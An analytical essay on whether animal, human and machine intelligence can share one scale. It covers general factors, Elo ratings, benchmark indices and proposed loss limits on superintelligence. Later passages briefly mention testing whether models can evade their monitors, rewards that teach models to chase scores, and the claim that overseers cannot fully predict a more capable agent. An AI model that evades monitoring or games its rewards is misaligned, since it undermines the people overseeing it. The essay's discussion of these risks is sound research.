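In the 1960s some psychologists arranged living species along a scale and described turtles and pigeons as behaving like fish on certain problems. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that this scale was a relic of the *scala naturae*, a ladder of beings that goes back to Aristotle. Explaining their point in an online psychology textbook, Russ Dewey writes that a rat that got a little smarter would not start to think like a cat. Cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees, and each species has been evolving separately for millions of years. Gary Greenberg replied to Campbell and Hodos by defending a modified scale based on levels of organisation.

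Hodos and Campbell were right that living species are not stages in a single lineage. But biologists can still rank species by a trait they can measure. Elephants are heavier than mice, for example, even though they did not descend from them. Intelligence is harder to rank than weight because there is no agreed way to measure it.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale. He notes that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. He also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. If he is right, no machine could ever dominate humans, which would be a bigger problem for the animal comparison than the lack of a single scale. However,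 such trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources. A van is faster than a bicycle and also carries more, because it has a powerful engine.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*) start from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that there is no definitive way to list all possible goals and environments or to weight them against each other, so two equally plausible models of general intelligence might give the same system very different scores. Human intelligence looks general partly because people test it in human surroundings, and humans would achieve few of their goals in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust.

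Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such an error does not show a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad abilities. They expect AI systems to stay uneven, so they think a machine with great strengths and lasting gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

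Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. If all plausible weightings put humans ahead, the order isn't arbitrary, even though the exact scores are. Their argument is strong against ranking closely matched minds but much weaker against the claim that humans are more intelligent than mice.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace disagreements like this to two conceptions of intelligence. Realists believe that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities with no common measure, and that each makes sense only in the setting that produced it. Pluralists therefore consider it impossible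 or meaningless to compare the intelligence of different kinds of system.

Desert ants illustrate the dispute. They find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can say that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. The pluralist answers that "planning a route" is a human observer's description, and that ants and humans face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

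Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with this strict form of pluralism. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A strict pluralist also has to reject the statement that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, so the animal comparison fails at its starting premise. Some researchers take an intermediate position and say only that one system is more intelligent than another at a particular task. On that view, people can still use the animal comparison if they name the tasks.

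### Correlated abilities in people and animals

Someone can grant that intelligence has many parts and still defend a single scale by arguing that the parts are correlated. Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence with strength. Calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, boxing and many other things. It may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Tyson and the grandmother are like Z and Y in the example above, and Einstein and Beethoven are like X and Y.

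Alexander cites figures to show that the two concepts are about equally useful. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Grip strength in people's two hands correlates at 0.76. He accepts that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights.

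Statisticians often summarise such correlations by principal component analysis. They begin with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and convert all the tests to a common scale. They then find the weighted sum of test scores on which the test-takers differ most. This is the first principal component, and the usual measure of its importance is its share of all the variation in the table. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is:

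(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Two tests that correlate at 0.72 give a share of 86%, but even two unrelated tests give 50%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were used.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Several theories accept the regularity but explain it without a single capacity, for example by proposing that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes.

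Researchers have looked for *g* in other species by giving many members of one species the same set of tests. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, studies have reported it in primates, mice, dogs and some birds, where it typically accounts for about 40% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that such searches have generally succeeded in a wide variety of species, citing a 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues among other evidence. It also mentions an exception, song sparrows, whose results required two factors. In a series of experiments in which mice did five learning tasks, the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation.

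Poirier and colleagues (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion after pooling 555 correlations from animal studies and finding an average of only about 0.19. This average can still be consistent with the other results. With five tests, it gives the first component a share of 35%, which is above the 30% mark that *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives for a general factor. The shares of 38–43% in the mouse experiments imply average correlations of at most 0.23 to 0.29. "A general factor with 40% of the variation" and "weakly correlated abilities" can thus describe the same animals, and the second description gives a better idea of how often one mouse will beat another at everything.

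It is also unclear what causes the factor. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests support it. Animals may do well on a set of tests mainly because they learn associations quickly, while people may rely more on working out rules. *A Modular Mind?* describes a rival view that minds consist largely of specialised modules that evolved separately. Brain damage can destroy some abilities and spare others, which is some evidence for that view.

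Even a strong general factor within each species would not show that mice rank below dogs. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* is a feature of the population tested and does not measure how general any individual is. A species of identical, extremely versatile animals would have no general factor, because the factor is derived from differences between individuals. Ranking species requires comparisons between them, which are harder to interpret. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* mentions an analysis of several groups of primates that found signs of a common dimension, but warns that such correlations may be spurious.

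### General factors in AI models

AI models are easier to study than animals in one respect, since hundreds of them have taken the same standard tests, called benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyses the data behind the group's index of 39 benchmarks. The first component captures about half of the variation and gives similar positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and common sense. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the rest. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks' rankings of the same models, and 0.68 when the benchmarks came from different fields.

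The second component has only borderline statistical significance. It has positive weights for tasks that involve operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

Other researchers have found a dominant dimension too. Krakauer analysed models released up to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger set of models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from a public leaderboard. Their methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

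| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the dominant dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | A large leaderboard sample | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |

These figures may exaggerate how closely the abilities are connected. Among children aged 4 to 18, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but among ten-year-olds the correlation would almost disappear. AI models vary in release date and size as these children vary in age. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will tend to agree with each other.

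Two of the studies each tried to remove one of these effects. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns found that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size, and that allowing for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of correlation therefore remained after accounting for either date or size, but neither study accounted for both.

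Whether to remove the effect of size is debatable. If a larger network is better at learning almost anything, size is one reason abilities go together, and a realist would welcome that finding. The correlation between children's foot size and vocabulary is different, because age increases each separately, so it isn't evidence that feet affect vocabulary. Kearns wants to measure capabilities rather than a design choice, so he has reason to remove the effect of size, but someone who only wants to know whether one model will beat another on most tests does not.

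The number of dimensions also depends on how one treats the scores. When Kearns allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of a test, he found two large factors instead of one dominant one, each accounting for about 40% of the shared variation. This happened whether or not he included size in the calculation.

Krakauer's analysis by period suggests that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer grants that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. A somewhat firmer result, based on all 19 models, is that advanced mathematics and science still went together after he removed the general factor, as did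 basic arithmetic and programming.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. The early success of language models suggested a deep world, since training them to predict the next word made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo suggested a contingent world, because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

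Both explanations allow a rough ranking of the models that companies now sell, but they differ on what to expect from a machine built for another purpose. Such a machine's success on a few difficult tests would be good evidence about its other abilities if one ability underlies them all, but not if developers improved each ability separately.

The correlations also don't show where humans belong among the models. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with small groups of people on adapted psychological tests. In one of these, Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. People scored about 81% on a version made of pictures and about 43% on one made of letters and symbols, whereas models tended to do better with text. In a search for tokens hidden in boxes, people's mistakes came mostly from forgetting where they had looked, while several models failed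 even with a complete record of their moves. The models' scores on the picture version of the matrices were almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. Newer models may not have these weaknesses, but the results show that a ranking based on one set of tests can fail to hold on another.

### A large gap without a single scale

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that intelligence is not one quantity and that greater intelligence may not always bring more power. They reply that the same is true of animals, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between humans and a superintelligence, even if the machine had its own limitations.

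*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends the same position with a joke from a satirical paper about "supersized machines". The satirical paper argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume and people disagree about which measure to use. The joke works because a cargo ship exceeds a person on all three measures, which makes it a case of dominance.

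The reply probably can't rely on strict dominance, even for humans and chimpanzees. Alexander doesn't believe that humans are smarter than chimpanzees in every way, although the best-known counterexample, chimpanzee memory for numerals, failed when chimpanzees were compared with trained people. But Kelly's squirrels remember more hiding places than any unaided person could. A person with a notebook could match them, but if tools count as part of human ability, this is no longer a comparison of individual intelligence.

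However, people can agree on the order without agreeing on the exact weights. X beats Y whenever the first task has a weight above 3/7, so everyone who gives that task at least half will rank X first. Yudkowsky and Soares can likewise say that the machine would be superior on the tasks that matter, such as research, planning and persuasion, and that no reasonable weighting would let a few human strengths outweigh these. But they would then have to say what the tasks matter for, because the ability to write symphonies matters for some comparisons but has little to do with who controls a power grid.

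A weakness matters less when a mind can choose its own tasks. A commenter on *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* observes that people turn on the light when they enter a dark room instead of trying to see in the dark, and that AI systems could also learn to avoid what they do badly. A weakness matters more when an opponent chooses the task, as when researchers alter an image to fool a classifier.

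The reply therefore requires only that humans rank above chimpanzees and the machine above humans. The parrot, the octopus and the blue whale can stay unranked. Bostrom's definition supplies the second ranking, because anything that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest comes close to dominating them. The reply doesn't address Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about whether anyone can build such a machine.

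Without a single scale, people who use the comparison can no longer infer from a machine's success on a hundred tasks that it will succeed on the next one, unless they have evidence that the abilities go together. They also can't use a graph that shows intelligence rising exponentially, since, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, its vertical axis assumes a linear order. Nor can they say that one gap is as large as another. Suppose Z outscores X by 1 point on one ability and 5 on a second, and outscores Y by 5 and 2. Z is ahead of both under any positive weights, but which of them is closer to Z depends on the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Z is 2.2 points ahead of X and 4.1 ahead of Y, while with the weights reversed it is 3.8 ahead of X and 2.9 ahead of Y.

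## How far apart animals, humans and machines would lie on such a scale

Someone who ranks minds in a single order still has to say how far apart those minds are. The best-known answer is a drawing that Yudkowsky used in his lectures and discussed in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then draws a much longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. Future machines would go to their right.

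The drawing shows a narrow human range with a lot of room above it. The distance claim requires only the room above. A superintelligence could be further above Einstein than Einstein is above a chimpanzee even if the village idiot were halfway between Einstein and the chimpanzee. The width of the human range matters more for forecasts, because if it is narrow, a machine that has just caught up with the least able people is already close to overtaking the most able.

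### Similar brains and unequal results

Yudkowsky draws the human range so narrow because human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes may differ only by what he calls engine tweaks. He thinks the village idiot differs far more in design from a chimpanzee than from Einstein, and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

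Chimpanzees have those three brain parts too, so the list does not separate them from people. More basically, similar designs can perform very differently. Changing one character can stop a computer program from working, while a complete rewrite may leave its output the same. In the earlier calculation about techniques, a species that retained 99% of what it inherited ended up with ten times as many as one that retained 90%. Anyone who thinks that a modest change in the brain produced the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans already accepts that small differences in design can have large effects, and the differences between people could have such effects too. The chimpanzee's inability to tell the two men apart does not show that they are close, since someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't tell a club player from the world champion either.

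At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Each is right about some tasks. Almost every adult can hold a conversation and no chimpanzee can, so on a test of conversation people would score close together and far above the chimpanzee, as in the drawing. But if the test were to devise a new theory of gravity, nearly all adults would score zero along with the chimpanzee, and Einstein would score far above them.

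Yudkowsky's examples of minds smarter than Einstein come mostly from science fiction, such as a computer the size of a planet, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that evolution shaped people to hunt deer and argue over who got the meat, not to do science. A person has to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The pocket calculator proves that machines can be better than people at arithmetic. How much better they could be at running a laboratory or persuading a crowd is a separate question for each task.

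### What a distance requires

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. A statement such as "a thousand times smarter" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

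Most evidence about minds is ordinal, so it can rank them but not measure the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay about graphs of AI progress, gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but calling that person 50% better would be absurd. The distance claim compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs an interval scale, or at least strong reasons to think every reasonable scale would give the same answer.

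### The human range in chess

Chess has something close to an interval scale. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and the difference between two ratings predicts how they will do when they meet. For a player rated *d* points lower than the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9% of the available points. At 700 points, it is 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7%. In theory, the same gap gives the same expected score anywhere on the scale.

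Vinding uses these ratings to argue against Yudkowsky's drawing. A beginner has a rating of about 300 and an expert 2,000 to 2,199, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would have a rating of about 3,600. Carlsen is therefore some 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine, whereas the drawing implies that the gap above him should be the larger one.

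Programs now appear to have passed the ceiling that Vinding cited in 2020. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs, have since put the strongest version of Stockfish above 3,600. Either the estimate was too low or the two sets of ratings don't share a scale. The second is quite possible, since top programs hardly ever play rated games against people, and nothing else links their ratings to Carlsen's. But even if the true ceiling were 4,000, the human range would still be more than twice as wide as the gap between the best human and the ceiling.

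Draws are a bigger problem for the argument. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a program that rarely makes one will draw most of its games even against a perfect opponent. Suppose it draws 98 games out of 100 and loses two. Its score is 49%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of only seven points. If it drew 90 and lost ten, the gap would be 35 points. The perfect player might understand the game far more deeply, but its rating would be only slightly higher, because no result counts for more than a win and a careful opponent seldom allows one.

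*General capability* describes how organisers of computer tournaments deal with this. They start games from unbalanced positions, in which one side has a moderate disadvantage, to see which program is better at defending the weaker side or winning with the stronger one. Programs that would draw endlessly from the normal starting position then get different results, so the gap between two programs depends on where the game starts.

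So the ratings are much better evidence for Vinding's claim that the human range is wide than for his claim that there is little room above it. A beginner loses to an expert, who loses to Carlsen, and draws do little to hide those gaps. Chess itself may be part of the reason there is so little room at the top. In noughts and crosses, an attentive adult can already play perfectly, but we know of no comparable limit on how good a vaccine or an engine design can be. Vinding grants that chess does not reflect all relevant abilities.

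Even a short distance on the scale can be enough to decide a contest. The estimated ceiling is 718 rating points above Carlsen, and at that gap the weaker player scores about 1.6%, which could come entirely from draws, without winning a game.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Vinding also measures the range of human chess ability by how long computers took to cross it. They could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In that time, the computing power behind the programs grew about a million-fold, or about twenty doublings.

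AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated the same interval for several tasks. It estimates that machines took about five decades to go from beginner to superhuman in chess, nearly four in draughts and about three in Go. On ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph, programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The board game results are consistent with a wide range of human ability, whereas the ImageNet result fits a narrow one.

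But the time machines take to cross a range of ability measures its width only if they improve at a steady speed, and they don't. In Go, the best example, programmers spent three decades getting from beginner level to the top, while AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and covered the same range within days. The range was as wide as before, but DeepMind had found a faster method and had much more computing power.

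AI scores on recent tests have also risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

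Neither test covers the whole human range, so the results don't show that the range is narrow. Most adults would score close to zero on the FrontierMath problems, so a machine that solved none of them would roughly match the average adult. The fourteen months cover only the part of the range that the problems can detect, which lies among specialists. The figure for freelance work is a share of projects and doesn't show where an ordinary worker would fall. However wide the range may be, both results show that someone planning for superhuman systems can no longer count on decades between the first useful results and ones that match the best humans.

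### One ruler for many models

Benchmarks wear out as models improve, so a scale that covers many years has to join several of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

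This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capability, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would give sensible results. The resulting rankings broadly match users' experience.

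The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one. That alone would not make the spacing between scores misleading. But Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts capability, *C*, into a time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). The formula gives the following values for three OpenAI models.

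| | Capability (*C*) | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is slightly larger than the step from o1-mini to GPT-5 on the index, but in minutes the second step is almost six times as large as the first. The models are in the same order in both columns, and the scores don't determine which column has the right spacing.

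*General capability* makes this point with a later pair of models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings instead, the update is worth about 1.3 of them. There is some reason to count this way, since the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student may take minutes over a problem that would keep most adults busy for weeks, yet few would say that the student is thousands of times better at maths. But this argument relies on intuitions about how far apart people are, and the scale was supposed to establish that.

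The same difficulty affects claims about speed. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes a similar one in METR's time horizons. *General capability* suggests that a change in the benchmarks could make steady progress look like acceleration on the index. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where the new models are strong, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR also joined easy tasks to harder ones that separate models more sharply, so the two measures may share a flaw. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and real acceleration would produce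 much the same graph.

### Adding people to the ruler

A scale built for AI models does not yet measure their distance from humans. In August 2026 researchers extended Epoch's method to nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, but a single index could not fit both the people and the models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. To keep a single scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, so the position of humans on it depends on excluding the tasks they do best.

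They therefore switched to four scales, and the answer depended on the scale. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human group. On work as an agent, such as long programming tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average adult but not the experts. The fourth scale consisted mainly of old question-answering tests that nobody had run on recent models, so it provided little information about them.

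Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had data. The calculation did not produce one stable set of scales until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs the best models were below the average adult on abstract puzzles, but closer to passing every human group on work as an agent. In most runs, the researchers expected models to pass the remaining groups within a few years, so the exact distances may matter less than the direction. But the gap changes sign from one run to the next, so it can hardly support a comparison with the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

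Chimpanzees cannot be placed on this scale because they would score zero on a written mathematics test, as would a mouse. The formula gives a score of exactly zero only to a test-taker infinitely far below the benchmark, so a zero shows that the test-taker is far below it, but not how far. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem for GPT and GPT-2, the first two models in OpenAI's series, which would both get 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much more capable. Tests that chimpanzees can take, like those of Herrmann and colleagues, have the opposite problem, because human adults and advanced machines would get nearly everything right. A chain of overlapping tests could in principle connect the two ends of the scale, but it would need tasks that chimpanzees, children, adults and machines all find neither trivial nor impossible, and the spacing would still depend on the formula used to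 join the tests.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, an online post from 2025, rejects such drawings because models' abilities are so uneven. It cites Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could program and write in dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 got the same task right. Another expected machines to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought a single line would describe that change well enough. This is a fair defence of the drawing as an illustration of order, but it gives no reason to place the machine at any particular distance beyond Einstein.

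### A limit on how far machines may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, which would require measuring this distance. The limits would change as safety methods and human abilities improved. To set the thresholds, they favour perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

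Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*), and its overall loss is the average over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model that always narrowed the next token to two equally likely options, one of them correct, would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

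In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that benchmarks go out of date within a few generations of models, while loss has stayed informative. On OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on a first limit on loss and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

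OpenAI published no loss value for a person, so a limit on loss does not by itself set a limit relative to people. Someone would have to decide separately which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority. Past experience suggests this would be difficult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki likewise writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those values.

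The spacing is also uncertain, for a reason similar to the problem of draws in chess. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki warns that near this floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 21% of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%, nearly twice as much. If the floor is 0.30, the figures are 12% and 13%.

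Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each uses its own test data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft avoided this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. It needed OpenAI's permission to do this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that a common standard would need different test sets and a measure that doesn't depend on tokens.

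Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the attempt to find shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and write code, and can greatly increase its capability without changing the loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

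| | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost level on loss but 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated during those years.

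Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning at length makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. He argues that the first stage of training creates a model's hidden abilities and the second only draws them out, so researchers can use loss to anticipate abilities that no one has thought to test for. This is a reasonable argument for tracking loss but a weaker one for using it to measure how far a model exceeds people, because what a model can do to people depends on the abilities it has after both stages.

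Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He preferred a combination of benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Most of these would work without a scale that includes both people and machines. For example, testing whether a model can evade its monitors is useful even if nobody can say how much more intelligent the model is than the monitors.

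## Predicting the actions of a more intelligent agent

People who test whether a model can evade its monitors want to know what it will do, and they can run the test without knowing how much more intelligent the model is than they are. According to the opacity claim, such tests would stop working with a superintelligence, because humans could neither predict nor understand one. Either can be possible without the other, and the best-known argument is about prediction.

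Vinge encountered this problem as a fiction writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, he recalls trying to write a sequel of sorts about the first amplified human. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. Vinge later wrote that science-fiction writers in general had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

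### Why a weaker player cannot foresee every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the argument in terms of chess. Anyone who could predict exactly where IBM's Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

A person who could predict Deep Blue's move in every chess position, in the time a game allows, could play as well as Deep Blue. So if she can't play that well, there must be at least one position in which she can't predict its move.

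The argument shows only that a less intelligent agent can't predict every action of a more intelligent one. Showing that it can predict hardly any of them would take a further argument. Suppose a strong amateur guesses each of Deep Blue's moves with 95% accuracy, and her errors are independent. Her chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If she played her guesses against a grandmaster, she would usually depart from Deep Blue's choices at least once, and one bad move can be enough to lose. So one agent can get much better results than another that predicts most of its actions.

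Any tools that help a person predict an agent must also count toward her own ability. A reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so reproducing one second of its search at one position a second would take more than six years. A person with a computer running the same program could predict every move in time, but with that computer she could also play as well as Deep Blue, so Arbital limits the claim to prediction without machine aid. This limit matters for the animal comparison because developers can run copies of their models to see what the models do in a given situation, whereas no chimpanzee can run a copy of a human. These runs are informative only about situations that the developers have thought of and can reproduce.

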